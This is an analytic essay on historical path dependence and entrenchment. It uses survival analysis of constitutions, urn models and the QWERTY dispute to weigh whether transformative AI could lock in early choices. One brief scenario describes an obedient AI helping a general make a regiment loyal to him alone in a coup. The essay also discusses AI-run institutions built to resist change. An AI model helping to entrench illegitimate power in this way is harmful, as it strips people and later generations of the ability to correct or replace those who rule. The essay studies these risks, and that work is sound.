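# Historical path dependence as evidence about entrenchment after transformative AI

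## Why the persistence of old choices bears on AI

Political and social arrangements vary widely in how long they last. Constitutions are meant to endure, but half of all national constitutions are gone within about nineteen years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton). By contrast, *Legacies of the Reformation* (Ortiz-Covarrubias, 2026) finds that the map of Catholic and Protestant areas in western Germany still largely follows the boundaries that the Peace of Westphalia fixed in 1648, based on how things stood in 1624.

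This spread matters for advanced AI because some researchers think AI could let whoever holds power early on make their choices last for a very long time, perhaps permanently. Rulers and parliaments have tried to bind their successors for thousands of years, and the record of those attempts is the closest thing to data on the question. The data is imperfect because past rulers all died and relied on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, and AI might remove both limits.

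### Path dependence, persistence and entrenchment

An outcome is path-dependent when it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone another way. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economist Paul David (1985), gives the classic definition, which covers sequences of economic change in which events far in the past, including chance ones, have an important influence on the outcome.

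David illustrated the idea with a standard urn model from probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. At the start, every long-run share of red from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If the urn holds 80 red balls and 20 blue ones after 98 draws, the long-run share of red will settle between 72 and 87 per cent with about 95 per cent probability. A blue ball can still come out at any draw, but the early draws have largely determined the long-run share. In a version with stronger feedback, which David thought closer to real competition between technologies, one colour's share approaches 100 per cent with certainty, but nobody can tell beforehand which colour.

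Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, applied path dependence to politics and complained that social scientists often used the term without defining it. He argued that small events can have large political consequences, and that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse once a country has started on them.

Persistence is a simpler notion: an arrangement, or its effect, is still present after a stated time. It says nothing about whether the original choice made any difference. A town that opened its first school in 1850 probably has a school today, but it would almost certainly have one anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, therefore separate how long a feature of the world lasts from how much of its value anyone can attribute to the event that produced it. Counterfactual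 persistence puts the two together. It is how much likelier an arrangement is to exist at a later time because someone chose it earlier:

counterfactual persistence at time *t* = P(exists at *t*, given that it was chosen) − P(exists at *t*, given that it was not)

With made-up numbers, the school might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, and a railway gauge 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Both have lasted a century and a half, but only the gauge provides much evidence about the power of early choices.

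Entrenching an arrangement means making it hard for others to change. A rule that amendments need a two-thirds majority entrenches a constitution, and a secret police can entrench a dictator. Entrenched arrangements often fail to persist, as the record of constitutions suggests. An arrangement can also last for generations without being entrenched, because nobody much minds it.

### What counts as lock-in

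Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. On their definition, a feature of the future is locked in at a given time if its long-run state was notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards. The urn fits this definition well, and so does human extinction, which they give as an example.

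Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in differently, as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This is probably closer to what most people understand by the word. It is also close to the usage in studies of technology, where lock-in refers to the processes that make a choice difficult to reverse (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). Finnveden and colleagues object that "impossible to change" has to mean impossible for somebody, and it is often unclear who should count. For example, a government might build AI guardians that have the power to rewrite its laws but never will, because they have a built-in aversion to doing so. It is unclear whether change would then be impossible. A definition in terms of probability avoids this problem.

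This definition of lock-in has a drawback, which its authors admit. It covers both a clique that rashly entrenches its first guess about how society should look and a society that has deliberated for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind, even though the second remains open to argument.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this is the best definition of "lock-in" available but still prefers to drop the term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that it suggests a state with no exit, which leaves out rulers who could change course at any time but don't. Defining it as a state that persists doesn't work well either, because a society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, or might keep changing its government along a path set by one early event. In his example, whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the arrival of superintelligence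 could matter for the very long run, even if the dominant country's regime later changes a great deal. There is also no sharp line between "notable" and ordinary uncertainty. MacAskill instead uses the term "persistent path-dependence", which he treats as a matter of degree. An effect qualifies if it could easily not have occurred, if in expectation it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it changes how good we should expect the future to be.

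### What AI might make feasible

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more specific idea: AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Finnveden and colleagues make three claims about what would become feasible once AGI exists:

- People could preserve detailed specifications of values and goals far into the future without losing information, since digital error correction can keep copies exact.
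- With enough investment, they could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those values faithfully, until something external stopped them or the values themselves called for stopping.
- Such an institution could carry on for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions, provided that most of the world's economic and military power stood behind its creation and that it had the means to defend itself.

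These claims are about feasibility, and the paper contains little about whether anyone would want to do this. Its authors are most confident about storing information and about defending a dominant institution from outsiders. They are less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals as they learned new things, and concede that they cannot rule out every source of drift, meaning gradual change that nobody openly decided on.

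They also don't treat durability as bad in itself. Preserving a liberal democracy for a very long time requires some of the same mechanisms as preserving a dictatorship. They suggest that an institution might resist all change except through a few approved routes, such as voting or moral reflection.

### Narrow and ambitious alignment

Much depends, then, on which goals the AI systems inside such institutions pursue. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contrasted two targets. A narrow system learns its user's immediate aims, for instance that she wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. An ambitious system learns what she wants over the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing her goals after she dies. Christiano thought the narrow target was much more tractable. He was unsure whether a less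 than ambitious target would solve the problem people ultimately care about, but he argued that narrow systems could go a long way by helping people stay in control of their AI and work out what they want.

In arguments about the long-term future, the contrast between narrow and ambitious alignment has a moral side that Christiano's version lacks. Narrow alignment means making AI reliably do whatever its principals (the people or bodies it acts for) want. Ambitious alignment means giving AI goals that would make the long-term future good, not just making it obedient. A system that had perfectly absorbed a tyrant's plans for the next thousand years would be ambitiously aligned in Christiano's sense but not in this one.

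MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss a similar choice between "obedient" and "ethical" AI in Forethought's *AI character is a big deal* (2026). In one of their scenarios, a general planning a coup tells the AI in charge of building up a new regiment to make the regiment loyal to him alone. An AI that follows instructions and has no specific rule against this one does as he asks, while an AI with different training refuses and reports him.

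How long arrangements last affects which kind of AI we should build. Narrowly aligned AI obeys its principals and has no preference of its own about who should rule in fifty years. If power changes hands as often as it has in the past, the systems will serve new principals as readily as the old ones, and later generations can undo the mistakes of the first. Narrow alignment would then leave the future about as open as it was before. But the first principals can also order their AI to make sure that nobody ever replaces them. If such orders work, whoever was in charge when the systems became powerful enough to carry them out will control the long-term future.

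In an essay that S.K. reposted with comments as *Beren's essay on obedience and alignment*, the alignment researcher Beren writes that obedience reduces the problem of aligning AI to the older problem of keeping powerful people in line, which societies have some experience with. But he worries that the customary checks work when a bad actor is much weaker than everyone else combined, and that a bad actor who controlled an obedient superintelligence would not be. He would rather rely on a publicly debated constitution for AI. S.K. replies that people might give an AI values, realise later that those values were flawed, and find that they could no longer change them. Durability therefore makes mistakes more serious under ambitious alignment, where the designers may write down the wrong values, as well as under narrow alignment, where the wrong people may be giving the orders.

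### The wash-out objection

All of this assumes that present choices can have lasting effects. The wash-out objection is that the effects of present choices mostly become negligible over a long enough time. It comes up most often in debates about longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very long-run future.

The philosopher David Thorstad points to studies of cities bombed in Japan and Vietnam, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper on the scope of longtermism. Half a century later, researchers could detect no effect of the bombing on population size, poverty rates or consumption. If bombing a city has no detectable effect on these measures after fifty years, we should be suspicious of claims that subtler interventions will matter in a million years. Thorstad accepts that some events have long-lasting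 effects, but he thinks there are few established examples and that some of them have other explanations.

Another version is about what we can predict. An effect might last and still be no guide to action, because nobody could have predicted it. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds models around the assumption that predictable differences get harder to make the further ahead one looks. In Webb's *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (2021), an altruist receives signals about the future value of different projects, and the signals get noisier with distance. The stakes may also rise with distance, so the result depends on whether the stakes or the noise grows faster. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further and argues that we can't be justified in believing that any action now available to us will have a non-negligible positive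 influence a billion years from now. One of his reasons is that we can't tell which actions are more likely to turn out well. Evidence about durability doesn't answer that point, since an arrangement could last forever and we might still not know whether it was good.

MacAskill replies mainly to the causal version. He grants that civilisation has constantly changed but denies that it must keep changing. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The analogy shows only that a turbulent past is compatible with later stability. His argument that civilisation will in fact settle relies on technology. He argues that people have failed to control the future because they die, cannot fix the values of the next generation, and have no institution that reliably represents them after death, and that AI could remove all of these limits.

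He also argues that nobody would need to achieve permanence in one step. A world government that could secure its power for ten years might use that time to develop the means of lasting another twenty, and use those twenty to prepare for forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, entrenchment for a few decades, which is ordinary by historical standards, could be enough to start the process if it came at the right moment. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

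Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, but he called that part "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock-in*.

### The argument from history

The historical record enters the dispute through an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past arrangements of various kinds lasted for certain lengths of time, some for a few years and some for centuries.
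2. They ended for causes that historians can identify. For governments, Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders and citizens, new technologies that favoured new values, and internal rebellion.
3. Transformative AI would remove or weaken some of these causes, and might strengthen others.
4. Therefore arrangements in force after transformative AI arrives would last longer than comparable ones did before, or less long, depending on which causes AI affects most.

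How long old choices lasted and what ended them are historical questions that archives and datasets can in principle settle. How AI would affect those causes depends on the technology and how people would use it. For example, historians can establish how often armies refused to fire on crowds, but they can't determine from that record whether anyone will build an army that never refuses.

The historical evidence could point to either more or less entrenchment after transformative AI. Much of the literature on lock-in emphasises the causes of change that AI would remove, such as the death of leaders. But MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and new technology has brought down old orders before.

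Removing one cause of collapse may also achieve less than it seems to. A regime that faces a 3 per cent risk each year of falling to invaders and a separate 2 per cent risk of falling to rebels will last about twenty years on average. Eliminating the risk of rebellion raises the average to about thirty-three years, because the risk of invasion remains. For an even chance of surviving a million years, the regime would have to reduce its annual risk from all causes, including any that historians have failed to list, to about one in 1.4 million.

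## Measuring how long arrangements last

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods that connect yearly risks to lifespans. Demographers and engineers use it to study deaths and machine failures, and it also works for constitutions and dynasties. The survival curve S(t) is the share of a group still in place *t* years after it began. The hazard rate is the chance that an arrangement ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. The half-life is the time by which half the group has ended. The hazard rates at every age determine the survival curve, and vice versa, as Toby Ord explains in *The Lindy Effect* (2023).

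### Constant hazards

If the hazard *h* is the same every year, then

S(t) = exp(−ht)

half-life = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693 / h

The nineteen-year half-life of national constitutions corresponds to a hazard of 0.693/19, or about 3.6 per cent a year. A half-life of 1,000 years would require a hazard of about 0.07 per cent a year, roughly 53 times lower.

If the hazard is constant, a constitution that has stood for a century is as likely to fall next year as one that came into force last month.

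### Rising and falling hazards

People and machines wear out, so their hazard rises with age. An institution might instead get safer as citizens grow used to it. The Weibull curve can describe either pattern:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here *s* sets the timescale (about 63 per cent of the arrangements in the group have ended by year *s*) and *k* sets the shape. The hazard at age *t* is (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1), which is constant if *k* equals 1, rises with age if *k* is greater than 1, and falls with age if *k* is less than 1.

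Two points on a survival curve are enough to find both numbers. According to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, half of constitutions are dead by age 18 and 19 per cent are still alive at 50. So

(18/s)^k = −ln 0.50 = 0.693

(50/s)^k = −ln 0.19 = 1.661

Dividing the lower equation by the upper one gives (50/18)^k = 2.396, so *k* is about 0.86 and *s* is about 28 years. Since *k* is below 1, the hazard falls with age, from about 5 per cent in the first year to 2.8 per cent in the fiftieth. On the same curve, the chance of surviving 1,000 years (*t* = 1,000) is about one in two billion.

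Nobody should believe that last number. Other curves that fit the early data about as well give wildly different answers at 1,000 years:

| Curve | Alive at 18 | Alive at 50 | Alive at 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 50% | 15% | 1 in 50 quadrillion |
| Weibull | 50% | 19% | 1 in 2 billion |
| Weibull, with 25% alive at 50 | 50% | 25% | 1 in 40,000 |
| Log-normal | 50% | 19% | 1 in 3,600 |

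The 25 per cent figure is included because Elkins and colleagues give it for survival past fifty years elsewhere in the same paper. Using it instead of 19 per cent changes the thousand-year estimate by a factor of more than 50,000.

The log-normal curve, whose hazard rises to a peak and then falls, passes through the same two points as the first Weibull curve. There is no general reason to prefer the Weibull. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measured how long facts in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) last before newer ones replace them, and found that the log-normal fitted better in every experiment.

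The actual hazard for constitutions doesn't closely follow a Weibull curve either. Elkins and colleagues found that it peaked around ages ten and thirty-five and fell little until almost fifty, after which there were too few cases to say much. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (Elkins 2009) reported a single peak at age fifteen, when about 27 per 1,000 constitutions ended each year, and a fall to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. Those rates are hard to reconcile with a nineteen-year half-life, because if no more than 27 per 1,000 ended each year, it would take at least twenty-five years for half of them to end. The curve is therefore somewhat uncertain even at ages with plenty of data. The oldest constitution in the 2007 data was 217 years old, and a forecast for year 1,000 extends to more than four times that age.

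### Mixtures of fragile and stable cases

A group's hazard can fall over time even when no member's own hazard does, so a falling hazard doesn't establish that arrangements become more entrenched with age. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives the example of released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each of them may reform gradually, or the group may be a mix of people with a high constant risk and people with a low constant risk, in which the high-risk people reoffend and leave the group early.

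In one of their cases, 80 per cent of the group has a hazard of 6 per cent a year and the other 20 per cent has a hazard of 1 per cent. Starting with 1,000 members, this gives:

| Year | Fragile members left | Robust members left | Hazard of the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 5.0% |
| 25 | 179 | 156 | 3.7% |
| 50 | 40 | 121 | 2.2% |
| 75 | 9 | 94 | 1.4% |

If the arrangements in the table were regimes, each regime's yearly risk would stay the same however long it lasted. A fragile one that reached fifty years would still face a risk of 6 per cent a year, so a ruler who planned to become secure just by holding on would be making a mistake. A historian who had only the right-hand column might wrongly conclude that a regime more than halves its yearly risk by lasting fifty years.

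Ord describes this as a difference between evidence and cause. Long survival is evidence that something was robust, whether or not surviving made it more so. Finding out whether it did would require inspecting individual cases closely or running repeated trials on a single case, and historians can only inspect cases.

Mixtures of constant hazards can only produce a falling group hazard, so they can't explain a hazard that rises and then falls, as in the constitutional data. Vaupel and Yashin show that a small immune minority can help produce this pattern. In their example, 95 per cent of a group has a hazard that starts at zero and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year, while the remaining 5 per cent never fails. The group's hazard rises to about 6.4 per cent around year 44, then drops below 1 per cent by year 75 because nearly all the remaining members are immune, even though the vulnerable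 members' hazard keeps rising throughout.

The same mathematics applies to a single arrangement if nobody knows its hazard. Ord supposes that the hazard is constant but equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. Each year of survival makes the higher values less likely, and in the long run the expected hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of years survived. The median estimate of the time remaining is about another *t* years. This is a version of the Lindy effect, in which things that have lasted longer tend to have more time left. The effect continues indefinitely only if hazards arbitrarily close to zero are possible. If every arrangement of the kind faces a yearly risk of at least, say, 0.1 per cent, the effect eventually fades.

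### Why averages say little about rare stable states

If one in a hundred constitutions in a large group with a half-life of 19 years became indestructible, the group's half-life would rise to 19.3 years, a change too small to detect in a real dataset. But after 200 years about 94 per cent of the surviving constitutions would be indestructible, and after 1,000 years all of them would be. We can therefore learn almost nothing from how long a typical constitution lasts about whether such exceptions exist.

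An arrangement that is at risk at first could also last a very long time if its hazard falls quickly enough. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. Suppose a government's first stage lasts ten years, each later stage is twice as long as the one before, and every stage carries a 10 per cent risk of failure. The government has about a one-in-six chance of surviving seventeen stages, which total more than 1.3 million years. Its annual risk keeps falling because each stage spreads the same 10 per cent over twice as many years.

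The result depends heavily on that 10 per cent, which is an invented figure. If it were 50 per cent per stage, the chance of completing all seventeen would be about one in 130,000. MacAskill's argument therefore works only if a government keeps improving its defences with a small chance of failure at each step, however long the steps become. We can't tell from the average lifespan of past governments whether that is feasible, because few of them had any means of doubling their security in each period.

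### The argument that permanence is almost certain eventually

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* contains a short argument that society will probably stabilise sooner or later, whatever happens this century. If there is some fixed chance *p* each year of entering a permanent state, the chance of having avoided one for *n* years is

(1 − p)^n

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With *p* at 0.1 per cent, the chance of having entered a permanent state is 63 per cent after 1,000 years and over 99 per cent after 5,000. Even with *p* at one in a million, entry becomes more likely than not after about 690,000 years. The asymmetry does all the work here: society can fail to settle any number of times, but needs to settle only once.

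The arithmetic is correct. The assumptions are much more doubtful.

A permanent state has to be possible. If the most stable states are merely very durable, society will enter and leave them repeatedly. Suppose society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a durable state and, once in it, a 0.01 per cent chance each year of leaving. In the long run it spends about 91 per cent of its time in durable states, each lasting 10,000 years on average, but none of them determines what happens after it ends. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so the question is not really whether its rule could last forever. His objection to the word "forever" is fair, but a regime that lasted a billion years would be permanent enough for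 most purposes.

Society is also certain to enter a permanent state eventually only if the yearly chance doesn't shrink too fast. If it starts at 1 per cent and each year is 1 per cent smaller than the year before, the chances add up to about 1 over all future time, and society has about a 37 per cent chance of never entering a permanent state. Ord makes the general point that if the total hazard over all time is finite, there is some chance of lasting forever, which in this case means society staying open forever. Uncertainty about *p* also limits how confident anyone can be of eventual entry. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that no permanent state is possible can't put the chance of eventual entry above 70 per cent, however long the future is.

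Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* addresses the case where the chance of reaching a stable state shrinks over time. If many stable states are reasonably likely now and later become permanently very unlikely, something must have made them so, and that is already a kind of stabilisation. A world that could never again fall under one government would have settled at least that question. The paper gives the example of independent groups spreading through space in different directions until global coordination is permanently out of reach, which it counts as lock-in. This argument supports a weaker conclusion, that some features of society will almost certainly stabilise, and those features might leave nearly everything else open.

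Extinction is also a permanent end state, and it can happen before society reaches any of the others. If the yearly chance of extinction is three times the yearly chance of entering a stable political order, extinction comes first three times out of four. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) distinguishes four families of long-run scenario: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Recurrent collapse is hard to fit into this argument, because a civilisation that keeps collapsing and rebuilding might never settle, or might settle only into the cycle itself.

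Even if all the assumptions hold, the argument doesn't establish when a stable state will arise or which one it will be, so it can't show that the people who first control advanced AI will determine the outcome. History is some evidence against high values of *p*. If *p* had been 0.1 per cent a year for the past 5,000 years, the chance of reaching the present without a permanent political order would have been less than 1 per cent. But that is evidence about *p* under past technology, and the dispute about AI is over whether *p* is about to change.

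### Lasting and making a difference

A survival curve measures persistence, but counterfactual persistence also depends on whether the arrangement stays absent where people didn't choose it. Tarsney calls this "complement persistence".

Suppose that countries with a certain law repeal it at a rate of 1 per cent a year, and countries without it adopt it at a rate of 3 per cent a year. The law has a half-life of 69 years. But the effect of having adopted it at the start, measured as the difference in the probability that the law is in force, is

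exp(−(0.01 + 0.03)t)

which has a half-life of only 17 years. In the long run about three-quarters of countries will have the law on the books at any given time, regardless of where they began.

Tarsney's model of the far future has the same form. He multiplies the value of an intervention by exp(−rt), where *r* is the combined rate of all events that would make the initial choice irrelevant, in either direction. He keeps *r* constant for simplicity and because he wants assumptions unfavorable to longtermism, but he acknowledges that many people expect the risk of catastrophe to decline. If it does, differences would last longer than his formula implies.

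How long an arrangement lasts also depends on what counts as survival, since its name or text can persist after its content changes, or the reverse. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as ended when a country replaces it without following its amendment procedure. By that rule, Afghanistan had a new constitution in 1990 although little in it had changed, while South Korea kept the same one despite thoroughly rewriting it through amendments. Across 92 features of the texts, new constitutions correlate with the ones they replace at 0.53, and constitutions amended in a given year correlate with their earlier versions at 0.98. If those small changes compounded, roughly thirty years with amendments would alter a text about as much as replacing it, but the constitution would still count as surviving.

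There are at least two ways to measure how long an arrangement lasts: by the time between its adoption and repeal, or by how long its content persists. Content is usually more important for lock-in, because a tyrant's programme could persist under a democratic name. Unfortunately, most long-run data consists of adoption and repeal dates, which are much easier to collect than measurements of content.

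### Which cases get counted

If 1,000 constitutions all had a constant half-life of 19 years, about four would reach the age of 150. Someone who studied only those four would find features they shared and might conclude that these made them last, even though they survived by chance. This is survivorship bias, and it affects any list of famous old institutions. Short-lived institutions are also less likely to have left archives or attracted a historian.

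Sampling only what exists today causes a milder form of the problem. At a hazard of 3.6 per cent a year, the average constitution lasts about 27 years, but those in force on any given date will last about 55 years in total on average, because longer-lived constitutions are in force on more dates. Excluding everything still in force causes the opposite error, since the most durable cases are the least likely to have ended. Elkins and colleagues address both errors by trying to list every constitution of every independent state since 1789. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force, and they treat the current age of those 192 as a minimum lifespan. They left out a handful that began and ended within one calendar year, so their figures slightly understate how many constitutions ended very early.

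Even with a complete list, one must choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with a new one. Constitutions lasted 10.2 years on average in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America, 19 in Asia and 32 in Western Europe. If the risk of ending were the same every year, a constitution with the African average would have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of lasting a hundred years, and one with the Western European average about 1 in 23. The average also fell over time, from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since. A new constitution in Ghana is an African constitution, a recent constitution and a constitution in general, and no statistical rule determines which of these classes is the right one to use.

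Broad classes also create a problem because they pool unlike things, producing the mixtures described above. Ord gives the example of a varied collection of radioactive isotopes, which decays more and more slowly over time even though each isotope decays at a constant rate. Someone who pooled juntas, churches and railway gauges would very likely find that old arrangements end at a lower rate than new ones, but that pattern would be weak evidence about any particular junta.

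The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed a method that avoids reference classes. If the present is a random moment in something's lifespan, there is a 50 per cent chance that it falls in the middle half, in which case the thing will last for another one third to three times its current age. On a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, Gott predicted that it would stand for another 2.66 to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later. Of 313 world leaders in power when his paper appeared in 1993, about 94 per cent left office within the method's 95 per cent prediction range.

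The predictions are well calibrated but may not be very useful. Ord shows that if we predicted that everyone would live as many more years as they already have, we would guess too high half the time and too low half the time, even though we would give a toddler two more years and a ninety-year-old another ninety. We can do better by using what we know about the kind of thing in question, but then we have to choose a reference class again. We know a good deal that is relevant to an institution run by AGI, but none of it comes from observing how long such institutions last.

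Written records go back only about 5,000 years, which limits what even a perfect track record could prove. If a single institution had survived that whole time, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its annual chance of ending, if constant, was below about 0.06 per cent. That is compatible with a half-life of less than 1,200 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance that an unbroken run will end, gives the institution a 1 in 5,002 chance of ending in the following year and a median of 5,000 more years of survival.

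To show with the same confidence that a type of institution has an even chance of lasting a million years, historians would need about 4.3 million years of observation without a single failure. They could in principle reach that total by adding up the years of many institutions, such as nearly 900 that each lasted 5,000 years. But all of those institutions would have to share the same hazard, and no such collection exists in the historical record.

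## Technical standards and the cost of switching

The QWERTY keyboard dates from 1873, and the most common railway gauge (the distance between the rails) comes from coal tramways older than the steam railway. Both have outlasted nearly every constitution, although nobody enforces either. They persist because each person who adopts a standard makes it more valuable to the next, an effect called increasing returns. A railway that matches its neighbour's gauge can run trains straight through, and a typist who learns the common layout can work in any office.

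### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur set out the best-known model of this process in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. According to IIASA, the research institute that issued it, the paper went through fourteen rewrites before a journal published it in 1989.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, and each picks whichever pays more at that moment and keeps it. With the numbers that Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, adapts from the 1989 version, the payoffs are:

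preferred technology: 10 + 0.1 × (number who have already adopted it)

other technology: 8 + 0.1 × (number who have already adopted it)

The process then runs as follows:

1. At first everyone takes the technology they prefer, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if by the toss of a coin.
2. A lead of 20 adopters is worth 2 units, which exactly cancels the preference for the other technology. Once A is 21 ahead, even people who lean towards B do better with A.
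3. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow.

One technology is certain to win eventually, after an average of 441 adopters (21 squared), but no one can predict which from the preferences and payoffs alone. A lead of ten adopters raises technology A's chance of winning from 50 to 74 per cent.

A small subsidy can tip the outcome before lock-in but soon becomes useless afterwards. A hundred adopters after lock-in, A is 121 adopters ahead, and B's backers would have to pay each newcomer more than 10 units, as much as B was originally worth to people who lean towards it, to win over even those people.

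Arthur contrasts increasing returns with diminishing returns, where a technology becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. Hydroelectric power, for instance, gets more expensive as it spreads because engineers use up the best dam sites. Early leads therefore shrink, and the two competing technologies in his model end up with equal shares. Chance events have lasting effects only when adoption makes a technology more attractive.

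### A few draws from the urn

The Pólya urn that David used shows the effect of early chance more simply. The urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, say red and white, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red first is 1/2. After one red the chance of another is 2/3, and after two it is 3/4. The chance of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the chance of three heads in a row from a fair coin.

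The first draw moves red's share from 50 per cent to 67 or 33. The hundredth draw moves it by less than one percentage point, because by then the urn holds about a hundred balls.

Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied urns in which the chance of adding a colour is not proportional to its share. Suppose the chance of adding red is r²/(r² + b²), where *r* and *b* are the numbers of red and blue balls, and the urn starts with one of each. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw is 4/5, rising to 9/10 and then 16/17 if red keeps coming up. There is a 54 per cent chance that blue never comes up. In the ordinary urn, where the chance of adding a colour equals its share, blue is certain to come up eventually. The squared version has the stronger feedback that David thought more realistic, and it suits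 standards well, since people who need to be compatible with others will seek the majority's choice.

### Whether markets get stuck with the worse option

In Arthur's main example, neither technology is better for everyone. He also gave an example in which all adopters have the same payoffs: 10 + 0.1*n* for A and 4 + 0.3*n* for B, where *n* is the number of previous adopters of that technology. The first person picks A, which makes A even more attractive to the second, and so on. Nobody ever picks B, although its payoff would be higher than A's if each had more than thirty previous adopters.

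Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, object that somebody could profit by preventing this. If a company owned B, it could pay early adopters to choose it and charge later ones more. On Arthur's numbers, the company would have to pay the first adopter a little over 6 units and each later one less, for a total of about 63 units, before B could attract people without payments. The first hundred adopters would together be 390 units better off than if they had all chosen A, so the company could easily recover its outlay. Adopters who could foresee the payoffs might also agree among themselves to choose B.

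This objection is a good one where someone owns the better technology and knows it is better. But Arthur modeled technologies that nobody owns, and Puffert argues that the historical cases mostly involve people who could not foresee the payoffs. No company owned a railway gauge, and the first railway builders were mostly thinking about local traffic.

To sort out such cases, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

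- **First-degree:** an early choice persists and does no harm. Someone who happens to part their hair on the left may do so for life.
- **Second-degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time, and changing it now is costly.
- **Third-degree:** the choice is worse, and people had a feasible way to avoid or correct it that was worth the cost, but they failed to use it.

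Liebowitz and Margolis accept that first- and second-degree path dependence are common, but doubt that anyone has found a case of the third degree, in which somebody should have avoided the mistake, in a private market. The distinction matters to them because only a third-degree case would show that a market had failed. It matters less for how long early choices last, because a mistake that nobody could have foreseen can last as long as an avoidable one.

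### The QWERTY dispute

In David's account, QWERTY began when Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the alphabetical keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival typewriters were appearing whose mechanisms didn't need that layout. One rival keyboard, the Ideal, had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

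David thinks QWERTY won because of touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which its inventors adapted to QWERTY from the start. Offices then bought machines to suit the available typists, and typists learned the layout that offices had. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

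David also called QWERTY the wrong system. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which supposedly showed that retraining typists on a layout designed by August Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis criticized this evidence in "The Fable of the Keys" (1990) and again in "Typing Errors" (*Reason*, 1996). In the Navy report, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak went from 32 to 56 words per minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while eighteen given more training on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the Navy's researchers measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests, which alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on the keyboard, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war, and by one account he ran the experiment himself.

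In the 1950s, Earle Strong ran a better-controlled test for the US government's General Services Administration and got the opposite result. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. The groups were small, but the result is much more believable than a ten-day payback. Hardly any employers switched, although a payback that fast would have given them a return of about 2,200 per cent a year.

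The reply is much less effective against David's history of how QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that fast typists also used rival machines in the 1880s, but as Puffert points out, they never addressed David's claim about typing instruction. Puffert also thinks QWERTY is somewhat worse than the alternatives. He cites an estimate by Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, that it is about 10 per cent less efficient. The studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most.

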